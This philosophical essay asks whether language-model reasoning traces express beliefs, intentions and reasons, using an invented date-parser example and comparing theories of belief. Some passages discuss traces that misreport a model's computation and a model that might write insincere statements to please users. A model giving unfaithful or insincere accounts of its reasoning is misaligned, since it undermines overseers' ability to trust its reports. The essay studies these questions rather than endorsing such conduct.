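# Whether the stated reasons and plans of language models can be analysed as beliefs, intentions and other propositional attitudes

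## What a propositional attitude is, and what a reasoning trace is

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting, supposing or intending, directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "Pia hopes that it will rain" each name a person, an attitude and a proposition. Philosophers disagree about what the attitudes are, and some deny that they exist. Still, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* points out, people constantly rely on them to explain and predict one another's behaviour. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes that she will be at tonight's party, we expect him to stay away, and that expectation would change if either his desire or his belief did.

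A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its final answer or action. Researchers also call it a chain of thought. Much of it reads like a report of attitudes. Take an invented example, in which a user asks a model to repair a program that prints the wrong dates. The model writes three lines in its trace and a fourth in its final message to the user:

- Line 1: "The dates come out wrong because the parser reads the month first."
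- Line 2: "Suppose the file came from the old system; then the day would come first."
- Line 3: "I will fix the parser, then rerun the tests."
- Line 4: "I changed the parser because it was reading the month first."

A parser is the part of a program that turns raw text into data. Line 1 looks like a belief, line 2 like a supposition and line 3 like an intention. Line 4 looks like a stated reason, a sentence in which the model says why it did something.

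### Attitudes and their contents

Reports of attitudes have the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition that is the attitude's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that what one person doubts or hopes, another might fear, believe or intend.

Attitude and content vary independently. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) treats intending to eat lunch soon as a relation to the proposition "I eat lunch soon". The same person could believe that proposition, want it to be true without expecting it, or suppose it to work out whether she would miss a phone call. She can also hold the same attitude towards different contents, for example believing both that two and two make four and that Paris is the capital of France.

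An interpreter who gets only the proposition or only the attitude right can go badly wrong. Chalmers observes that a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

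Some attitudes also come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the standard approach, someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open and nothing if it is shut.

Beliefs and desires differ in where the fault lies when they don't match the world. Someone who believes that a shop is open when it is shut is mistaken and should change her mind. Someone who only wants it to be open is not mistaken, though her desire is unsatisfied. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Belief has a mind-to-world direction, because it ought to conform to the world, while desire and intention have a world-to-mind direction. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the point in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows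 him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes down "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record.

This test separates line 1 from line 3 in the example. If the parser reads the day first, line 1 is mistaken and the model ought to correct it. If line 3 expressed an intention and the model never reruns the tests, the failure lies in what the model did afterwards. But "I will" can also introduce a prediction, which has the same direction of fit as a belief, so the wording of line 3 does not settle whether it expresses an intention. Direction of fit also does not distinguish desires from intentions, and line 2 fits neither pattern well. If the file came from somewhere else, nobody has made a mistake by supposing that it came from the old system. One usually supposes something in order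 to reach a conditional ("if the file came from the old system, the day comes first"), which one can then believe.

Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Her belief is dispositional, or standing, because she isn't thinking of it but can recall it when she needs it. When she is thinking of it, the belief is occurrent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute and may have this belief occurrently while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. Chalmers suggests "judgment" as a better word for the active state. On his account, occurrent attitudes in a neural network would lie in the activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers that training has set.

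This division seems to need an addition for language models. What a model picks up from the user's program during a conversation ordinarily does not change its weights, but persists because the program stays in the text the model is working from. A standing belief about this particular parser, if the model has one, would therefore depend on both the weights and the text.

### What propositions are

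Galileo might have said "La terra si muove", and an English speaker who agrees that the earth moves believes the same thing he did. What they both believe cannot be either the Italian or the English sentence, and philosophers who accept propositions say it is the proposition that both sentences express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), virtually all of these philosophers also agree that propositions are what is primarily true or false, and that a sentence is true only because it expresses a true proposition. They agree much less about what sort of thing a proposition is, and there are two main accounts.

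On the first account, propositions have parts, arranged much like the words of a sentence. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition composed of Jason (j), the loving relation (L) and Patty (p), written as [j[L[p]]]. "Patty loves Jason" expresses a different proposition because the same parts are arranged differently. Advocates of this account disagree about what the parts are. Chalmers describes them as concepts on the standard version. Others hold that a name contributes the named person or thing itself.

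The second account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A proposition is then the set of worlds in which the sentence is true or, equivalently, a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each world. Believing a proposition means ruling out the worlds outside the set. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks one advantage of this view is that it allows for partial belief. For example, a small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" can rule out some of the possibilities in which he is not a doctor, but not yet all of them.

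The worlds account draws too few distinctions. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so all mathematical truths correspond to the same set of possible worlds. On this account, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number, which seems absurd. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, for instance that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. According to the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have followed him.

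The choice between the two accounts hardly matters for line 1, because the parser could have worked differently, so the sentence is true in some possible worlds and false in others. The choice matters more for a trace that contains a proof. On the worlds account, every mathematical truth in the proof would express the same proposition, and it would be hard to say what any step added. The structured account is therefore safer for such traces.

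### Names inside reports of attitudes

Gottlob Frege raised a puzzle in 1892 that bears on anyone who puts a thinker's attitudes into words. The Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and both are the planet Venus. Taylor (1998), in *Propositional attitude statements*, sets the puzzle in terms of Hammurabi, the king of Babylon. Suppose that he did not know that the two were one planet, and consider:

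1. Hammurabi believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening.
2. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
3. Hammurabi believed that Phosphorus often rose in the evening.

The first two statements are true and the third seems false, although the third differs from the first only in using another name for the same thing. In most sentences, such a swap doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. For example, if Hesperus is a planet, so is Phosphorus. The tempting conclusion, which Taylor calls widely accepted, is that a belief report does more than attribute a property to the object named.

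Frege answered that a name after "believes that" refers to the believer's way of thinking of the object instead of the object itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out several objections, including one about words like "I". If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", his listeners can't tell from "I" how Alice thinks of him, but the report may still be true. Other philosophers, drawing on Bertrand Russell, accept that the third statement is true and explain why it sounds wrong.

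The accounts of propositions also differ in how they treat the puzzle. If a name picks out the same thing in every possible world, as Saul Kripke argued, then "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express one proposition if propositions are sets of worlds. They also express one proposition if the planet itself is the constituent. They express different propositions if the constituents are concepts, because someone can have two concepts of one planet.

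Something similar can happen with a trace. Suppose the parser in line 1 is a function that the program's author named "load_dates", and the model has not recognised that they are the same. A reader who reports that the model believes load_dates reads the month first may have turned a true report into a false one by changing the name. It is better to keep to the words in the trace, at least until there is evidence that the model treats both names as referring to the same thing.

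All this assumes that we can infer an attitude from a sentence. Kripke stated the principle behind that inference in 1979 and called it disquotation. Roughly, if someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, she believes what it expresses. Listeners usually assume that a human speaker meets these conditions. They can't simply assume this of a model, and knowing how the model produced the sentence helps them judge whether it does.

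### How a trace arises

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, often many billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while the model writes. Given some text, the model computes activations layer by layer and ends with a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then takes the whole text, now one token longer, as its input and computes again. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ for the text so far, each step is

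xₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ( · | x₁, …, xₜ),

where "~" means "drawn from the distribution". (In practice, systems store many of the earlier results to save work.) The same loop produces all four lines of the example. The model has simply learned to write a marker where the trace stops and the final message starts.

Because the draw involves chance, the same request can produce different traces. Another run might have given the display code as the cause. One trace is therefore weak evidence of a standing attitude, and finding out the model's dispositions requires many runs.

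Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so line 1 can affect what the model writes in line 3. Chalmers finds this at least analogous to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. He says that, in the best case, a trace could serve as a log of the system's attitudes in ordinary language. But he warns that traces often misreport the internal process and leave out a good deal of it. Much of the computation takes place in the activations between one token and the next, and the generation process doesn't require the text to report it.

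Training shapes the wording of a trace in two ways. A model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people, that often expresses beliefs, suppositions and plans. The model could learn where to use "suppose" and "I will" by imitation alone. Developers then often train the model further on problems whose answers they can check. In a simple version, the model writes many traces for one problem, a program grades the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Chalmers cites OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as a system that writes a trace before every response.

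If training rewards only the answer, a trace that misdescribes the model's computation gets the same reward as an accurate one when both lead to the right answer. This is a reason for caution about reading traces as reports of the computation. The steps may still contribute to the answer, since training favours steps that help the model reach it. A step can help by stating something that later steps use, or just by adding tokens, which give the model more computation whatever they mean.

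Many systems also let a model use tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and software outside the model runs it and adds the result to the text. After line 3, the model might write one command to edit the parser and another to run the tests. An observer can then check whether the model's actions follow its stated plan.

### What depends on the answer

Lying is usually understood as saying what one believes to be false, with the intention to deceive. If models have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot lie, even when they write falsehoods. Whether models have such attitudes also matters for explanation, because line 4 explains the change to the parser only if it gives the operative reason, the consideration that led to the change. On some ethical views, a being with desires has interests that others ought to take into account, so it could matter morally whether a model has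 desires of the relevant kind.

Someone with a trace in front of them has several decisions to make, and the early ones limit what they can conclude from the later ones:

1. Which standard to apply. Some theories of attitudes require a particular kind of internal state, others a pattern of dispositions, and others only that the attitude makes the best sense of the behaviour.
2. Whose attitude it would be: that of the model in general, of this one run, or of the character that the text presents.
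3. What the sentence means, including whether "the parser" refers to the actual parser.
4. Whether the sentence expresses a belief or a supposition, or is only a form of words.
5. Whether anything inside the model carries the same content and affects what the model does.
6. Whether one step is an inference from another or merely comes after it.
7. Whether the stated reason, as in line 4, is the operative one.
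8. Whether the stated plan, as in line 3, is an intention.

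## Choosing a standard for having an attitude

Two people could know everything about the model that wrote line 1 ("The dates come out wrong because the parser reads the month first") and still disagree about whether it believes this, because they hold different theories of belief. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sorts these theories into deep and shallow ones. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state of the brain or processor that represents something about the world and that the system can use when it reasons or decides. On a shallow theory, a belief is a disposition of the whole system, like a character trait, and many kinds of internal machinery could produce it. Some philosophers add that a believer must be conscious.

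The choice of theory affects what counts as evidence. A deep theorist will want to look inside the model, while a shallow theorist will want to see how it responds in many different situations. Someone who requires consciousness may think neither kind of evidence is enough.

### Representationalism

Representationalism is the main deep theory. In Jerry Fodor's version, thinking takes place in an inner language with its own grammar, and to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a sentence of that language. Ludwig's lecture slides, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, use the common image of a "belief box" where the believer stores these sentences. The box stands for a role rather than a place. Roughly, a sentence is in the box if the system treats it as true when drawing conclusions and choosing actions. The same sentence could instead play the role of a desire or a supposition.

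*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) summarises further conditions that Fodor set on the inner sentences. Each must have definite parts, and its meaning must depend on those parts and their arrangement. The thinker must also be able to form an unbounded number of thoughts and to recombine the parts of the thoughts it has. For example, a model that could represent the parser as calling the display code, but not the display code as calling the parser, would not meet the last condition. Fodor believed in such states partly because ordinary talk of beliefs and desires predicts what people do so well. He thought the best explanation was that beliefs and desires really exist, as structures in the brain.

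Weaker versions don't require inner sentences. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the general view as the claim that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. This claim doesn't specify how the state encodes its content, so a pattern of activations could qualify.

On either version, line 1 expresses a belief only if some state inside the model represents the parser as reading the month first and the model relies on that state. Line 1 by itself is weak evidence of this. A pattern of activations that is present when the code reads the month first and absent when it reads the day first would be much better evidence. If altering the pattern also changed the model's diagnosis and its later edit, the case for a belief would be strong.

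Being in the trace is not enough to put a sentence in the belief box. Line 1 is a candidate because it has grammatical parts, remains available to the model as it writes each later token, and can affect which file the model edits. But line 2, the supposition, is in the same text and is available in the same way. If line 1 expresses a belief and line 2 doesn't, the difference must lie in how the model uses them.

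Critics say that representationalism makes belief depend on how human minds happen to work, and this seems fair for some versions. Shevlin reports that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum treat several features of human psychology as essential to belief: people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence goes against them, and hold them more strongly the more often they come to mind. Language models are unlikely to meet these criteria. But an intelligent alien might not meet them either, and it would be odd to conclude that the alien had no beliefs because contrary evidence did not make it feel bad.

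Schwitzgebel extends the charge in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Suppose you have two friends, Trina and Jordan, and Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as she does but has a different internal architecture, so we say that he "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel points out that we would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, and he suspects that its meaning is what we meant by "believe" all along.

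A representationalist can reply that Trina and Jordan may share an internal state too, if we describe it abstractly enough. Shevlin compares the case to vision. Vertebrates detect light with one kind of cell and insects with another, so a biologist who wants to study vision across animals needs a definition that covers both. The weaker versions of representationalism give belief a similarly broad definition. The charge therefore seems to count against writing human quirks into the definition, but much less against requiring some internal state with the right content and role.

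### Dispositionalism

Schwitzgebel himself holds that to believe something is to have the dispositions characteristic of someone who believes it. A programmer who believes that the parser reads the month first will say so if asked, and will open the parser before the display code. She will infer that the program turns 3 April, written 03/04, into 4 March, and will feel surprised if a test shows otherwise. Schwitzgebel calls these dispositions behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal (relating to conscious experience). They hold only other things being equal, since she might keep quiet to spare the colleague who wrote the parser. No list of them is complete, but people who understand the word "believe" can add to one.

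He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but she counts as an extravert because of how she tends to act and feel, and a creature with a very different brain could be just as extraverted. To support treating belief the same way, he imagines an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most of us would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. We would not say this of a creature that had insides like ours but none of these reactions.

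On this view, line 1 is one manifestation of what may be a stable pattern. To test whether it is stable, an investigator could ask the model what 03/04 will turn into, tell it that a colleague blames the display code, or give it a new task in which the order of day and month matters. If the model keeps to the diagnosis and draws the right conclusions, most of the pattern is in place. A dispositionalist who cares only about behaviour could in that case say that the model believes the diagnosis. But nobody has shown that the phenomenal part of the pattern is present, and Schwitzgebel holds that something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case, matching one important part of the pattern and departing sharply from another.

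### Interpretationism

According to interpretationists, a system has the attitudes that best make rational sense of its behaviour. As Frankish explains, Daniel Dennett developed this idea by distinguishing three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will do what someone (or evolution) designed it to do. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its needs, senses and history, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. If a creature is dehydrated and can see a pool nearby, we expect it to go to the pool. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and "voluminously" from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

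He added that we should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictions we could not feasibly get another way, and that we should attribute content no more specific than those predictions require. A thermostat may qualify as a very simple believer, but we can't say it believes the room is too hot, because it can't tell rooms from other things. At most it believes that something is too something. The content of line 1 is much more specific, so an interpreter who attributes it needs equally specific behaviour as evidence, such as editing the parser and leaving the display code alone.

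Frankish tried the strategy on ChatGPT 3.5. It told him that the novelist Honoré de Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it answered that he wasn't. Frankish argues that the design stance would predict only that the model will give some appropriate reply. To predict which one, we have to treat the model as having beliefs about what the question means. Even on this generous approach, he argues, language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action, where an intentional action is one done for a reason.

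Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Editing the parser makes sense if the model wants the dates to come out right and believes the parser is at fault. It also makes sense if the model wants to satisfy the user and believes the user blames the parser. Observing more of the model's behaviour may show which pair to attribute, though philosophers dispute whether it always can.

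David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) widens the evidence. Lewis imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, and that we start with no knowledge of any of this. We do know all the facts about Karl as a physical system. The problem is to solve for the rest. Chalmers contrasts this with Donald Davidson's earlier version, in which the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on. He also proposes a counterpart for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts, including the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about the environment. (He would like to automate the job and keep a running log of the results.)

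Lewis's view therefore falls between the two camps, although Frankish, citing a different paper, lists him among the deep theorists. An interpreter who follows Lewis may use what goes on inside the model as evidence without requiring an inner sentence for each belief. For line 1, both Lewis's and Davidson's interpreters would look at what the model does next. Attributing the belief makes good sense of the model's behaviour if it edits the parser, runs the tests and revises its diagnosis when they fail, but explains nothing if it writes line 1 and then rewrites the display code.

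### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Ned Block devised a case that challenges theories based on behaviour alone. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe it in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a machine holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for what the user has typed and returning the stored reply. The database would include the request to repair the date program, followed by our four lines. The machine would pass any conversational test, at least if the conversation were short enough to be in the database. Yet it seems to have no beliefs about parsers or anything else, because whoever filled in the database did the thinking.

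An interpretationist can accept that Block's machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that theories like Dennett's and Davidson's already imply something similar, that a block of plain balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted exactly like a believer, although no such block is physically possible. Block's machine is harder to accept because we can explain how it produces its answers without mentioning beliefs.

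Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a trace is 100 tokens long and each token has just ten sensible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible traces for a single request, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Anything that behaves this well must work out its answers in a way that needs less storage, and interpretationists can say that their theory was meant only for things that could exist. This is a good reason not to worry about meeting such a machine, but it doesn't help explain what belief is, since the impossible machine still seems to lack it.

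The interpretationist can also follow Lewis and let internal facts count. The machine stores its reply about the parser and its reply about what 03/04 turns into as separate entries, so someone could change one without changing the other. A person who changes her mind about the parser will ordinarily change her answer about the date too, because both answers depend on the same belief. I think this is the interpretationist's best response to the case, but it gives up the idea that only behaviour matters and brings interpretationism closer to the weaker forms of representationalism.

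Language models are not like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the experimenters left out of the training data every game that began with one of them, the model played those games as well as the others.

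The model could still have memorised a particular sentence. Many programs confuse the day and the month, and the training data probably include many complaints about this, so a model might write line 1 without basing it on the code. An investigator can test this by making the parser read the day first and introducing a different fault. If the model still writes line 1, it is repeating a common diagnosis.

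### Consciousness and life

John Searle held that only conscious beings can have states that are genuinely about anything. On his view, if the model isn't conscious, line 1 doesn't express a belief, however well the model explains and repairs the fault.

One difficulty with requiring consciousness for belief is that many beliefs are not conscious. People keep their beliefs while asleep, and Shevlin notes that psychologists routinely speak of unconscious attitudes and biases. The requirement is more plausible if it applies to the believer rather than to each belief, so that only a being capable of conscious experience can believe anything. Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account of belief partly for practical reasons. When we ask what a friend believes, we usually want to know what she thinks and feels as well as what she will do. If someone consistently called dungarees hideous but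 felt delight at the sight of them, we would hesitate to say that she found them hideous.

The greater difficulty is finding evidence that would settle whether a system is conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that scientific and popular opinion strongly favours the view that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break, and he doesn't expect research to restore it, because any test would depend on assumptions about consciousness that some people in the debate reject. Someone who adopts this standard may therefore have to leave line 1 undecided for a long time.

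Other philosophers hold that a state can represent the world only if a process such as evolution selected it for doing so. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that training is such a process. They also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to change its beliefs in response to strong evidence. A model can respond to evidence that appears in its text, even though its weights are fixed. If the tests fail and it writes that the parser was not at fault after all, this looks very much like changing its mind.

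### The dispute over language models

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) argues that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can update its beliefs on evidence from that world. He compares two answers to the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, a human being, says he thinks it's Burundi. BOT, a fictional question-answering system built on a language model, also says Burundi. Bob can consult a map, ask someone who knows or argue the point, and change his mind as a result. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan distinguishes BOT from the bare model inside it, which only assigns probabilities to the next token and contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT as a whole has beliefs, but that the answer is no.

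Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that arguments of this kind rest on a philosophical mistake. Tracking the truth can help a system achieve some other goal, so they regard the question of whether language models have beliefs as largely empirical. Millière and Buckner make the related point that it is a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model only predicts tokens because developers first trained it to predict them. Both objections seem right about the bare model, but they are weaker against Shanahan's point about evidence, which concerns what the whole system can do in use.

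Shanahan (2024) qualifies that point in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explaining that he never meant to claim that such systems cannot have beliefs. He was asking when it is appropriate to use the word. He traces its use to situations in which someone goes and finds something out, for instance by walking over to a pot to see whether there is water in it. A simple chatbot can't do that. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as a system gains vision, the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and finally a body.

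The model in our example can open the parser, run the tests and get results that show it was wrong, which is a small-scale version of going to look at the pot. Shanahan's original argument therefore applies less strongly to line 1 than to what BOT says about Burundi. But he doesn't name a point where caution becomes entirely unnecessary, and a program's files are a small part of the world that people share.

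Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two. They first ask whether language models have internal representations, and they take five conditions from the leading theories of representation:

- The internal states carry information about the world.
- They have effects on what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in familiar ways.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
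- They arose through some process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five. The Othello model illustrates the first. Researchers trained a separate program to read the state of each board square from the model's activations, and the program was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

The second question is whether models have stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think nearly every theory of belief and desire requires these too, and they find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, break a task into parts, write a plan, follow it, and try something else when it fails. It is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the agent's goals and that an agent starts each session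 without memories of the last. They also cite Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do.

The first two of these worries don't seem decisive for line 1. A programmer who repairs a parser because her manager told her to still wants to repair it, and a belief about one bug need only last until the bug is gone. The dependence on prompts is more serious. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the greatest threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models, because a small change in wording can lead to very different behaviour. They offer two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own attitudes, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. If the second answer is right, the model can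 still have beliefs, but line 1 might be insincere, which makes the trace a less reliable guide to them.

They conclude that representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle the matter, since researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. But the instability could be a problem for representationalists too. A state might not count as a belief if it represents the parser correctly and guides the model's actions under one wording of the request but not another.

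Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that all this concedes too much to existing theories. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the view that language models have full cognition, including beliefs and desires. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, their argument starts from the observation that models can answer questions and make suggestions. In our example, the argument would be that the user asked what was wrong and the model told her, which ordinarily only a system with beliefs could do. An advantage of this approach is that we don't have to settle what belief is first. Its weakness is that someone who doubts that models have beliefs can equally doubt that they answer questions in the sense that requires beliefs. Shanahan would say that an encyclopedia also "tells" us things, but that we don't take this literally.

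### Two ways around the dispute

Chalmers suggests that researchers who want to avoid the argument about minds can work with generalized attitudes, which are belief-like and goal-like states defined so as not to require a mind. In some sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of raising it to 70, even if it has no beliefs. In the same sense, the model could represent the parser as reading the month first, and this could help explain why it edits the parser. The definition need not mention human biology or psychology, so it also avoids the charge of favouring human beings.

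Switching to generalized attitudes removes much of the original interest of the question. Showing that the model has something in common with a thermostat doesn't settle whether it can lie or has interests that matter morally. Chalmers accepts that finding out whether AI systems have genuine mental states is a separate project. He suspects that there are several notions close to "belief" and that disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal. He also admits that defining the generalized attitudes precisely takes work. Until someone does that work, "the model represents the parser as reading the month first" is not much clearer than "the model believes it".

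Schwitzgebel's alternative, "belief*" (pronounced "belief-star"), comes with a more definite test. It keeps the behavioural dispositions, and the cognitive ones that we can define in terms of behaviour, and drops conscious experience. A language model believes* something if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says so when asked directly.
- It often says so when the matter is relevant to something else it is writing.
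- It rarely denies it, denies what obviously follows from it, or claims not to know.
- It draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is about to write.
- All this remains fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought that models of that time had no belief* on such matters, but he was more willing to say that they believed* that Paris is the capital of France. Results like these go out of date quickly, so the test for line 1 is best run on the model that wrote it.

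Belief* does not require the inner life that Schwitzgebel considers part of real belief. Nor does it require a system to produce its answers in any particular way, so Block's machine would have beliefs* for as long as its database lasted. Belief* also has no sharp boundary, and Schwitzgebel recommends asking only whether an attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand. He expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk, and "the model believes" to slowly take on the meaning that "believes*" has now. Until that happens, a reader could easily mistake a finding about belief* for one about belief.

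### The eliminativist challenge

Some philosophers think the search for beliefs is a mistake even in humans. Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland regard belief and desire as crude notions from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their attitudes, and expect a mature science to do without them. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave an argument that applies directly to neural networks. When we explain an act by a belief, we assume that this belief rather than another led to it. But a network that stores many facts across the same weights may have no separate part for each fact, so there may be no answer to which fact led to a given output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs either.

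Chalmers replies that even if "belief" and "desire" are not the best categories, it is hard to explain what people or AI systems do without something like goals and models of the world. A description of the algorithm might predict every token without explaining why the system acted as it did, and it would miss what different systems have in common. He expects researchers to refine the attitudes and perhaps replace some, but not to abandon them altogether. He adds that a system can have attitudes without an architecture built around them.

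This answers the general challenge well, but it is less clear that it answers Ramsey, Stich and Garon. They could grant that talk of beliefs is useful and still ask whether one stored fact rather than another produced the edit to the parser. Dispositionalists can reply more easily, because they never claimed that each belief was a separate internal cause. Everyone else still has to find out by experiment whether particular contents in a model have separable effects.

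### Which standard to use

The choice of standard should depend on why someone is reading the trace. Interpretationism or belief* is enough for predicting whether the model will edit the parser. Deciding whether line 4 gives the operative reason for the edit requires knowing what produced the edit, so some form of representationalism is more suitable. Someone asking whether the model has interests that matter morally can't set aside the views that require consciousness. Naming the standard along with the verdict is safer, because "the model believes that the parser reads the month first" can be true on one standard and false on another.

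| Standard | What it requires | Decisive evidence | Likely verdict on line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism (Fodor) | A relation to an inner sentence with recombinable parts | Structured internal states that the model recombines and relies on | Open |
| Representationalism (weaker versions) | An internal state with this content and the right causal role | A state whose alteration changes both the diagnosis and the edit | Open, but testable |
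| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | A pattern of behaviour, inference and experience | Stable responses in many situations, and signs of experience | In-between at best, unless the model is conscious |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that the belief helps to make rational sense of | Successful predictions of edits, tests and revisions | A belief, if the model acts on it |
| Consciousness | A subject capable of experience | An accepted theory of consciousness that covers machines | Not a belief, on prevailing opinion |
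| Engagement with a shared world (Shanahan) | The ability to find things out and revise | Checking the code and changing the diagnosis | Belief-talk more apt than for a simple chatbot |
| Belief* | Stable answers and inferences | Repeated and varied questioning | A belief*, if the answers hold up |
| Generalized attitude | A belief-like state, with or without a mind | Depends on the definition | Probably a belief-like state |
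| Eliminativism | Nothing has beliefs | A better science that does without them | Not a belief, and the programmer has none either |

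## Deciding whose attitude it would be

Line 3 reads "I will fix the parser, then rerun the tests." In someone's diary, "I" would refer to the person who wrote it, and the intention would be hers. It is less obvious who wrote a trace. The weights and one or more machines helped produce it, and it is written in the voice of a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem, the problem of deciding which of a model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that it arises even for someone who treats talk of a model's mind as a useful fiction.

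The choice between the candidates matters if the user sends the same request in two separate conversations with the same model. In run A, the model writes line 1 and blames the parser. In run B, it writes "The parser is fine; the display code swaps the day and the month." The runs differed only in the random sampling of tokens. A person who believed both conclusions at once would be contradicting herself, but whether the two runs involve a contradiction of this kind depends on what holds the beliefs.

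### The weights and the machines

The weights last as long as the developer keeps them, so they could support a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. They are a poor candidate for the holder of a belief about this parser, because neither run changes them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers denies that the model is what we talk to. Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character.

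Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), starting from interpretationism. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. The model as a whole fails this test. If we said it believed the parser was at fault, we would predict run A correctly and run B wrongly.

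One could say instead that the model tends to blame the parser, perhaps in 80 runs out of 100. That would be a fact about the weights, but not a credence of 0.8, because the model might express complete certainty in every run and be certain of the wrong thing in 20 of them.

A machine running the model is at least a concrete thing that changes over time, but it may not take part in the conversation for long enough to keep the intention. A service may send successive steps of one conversation to different data centres, and one machine often handles many conversations at once. The machine that computed line 3 may therefore play no part in editing the parser, and could be computing run B in the meantime.

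### One conversation as the thinker

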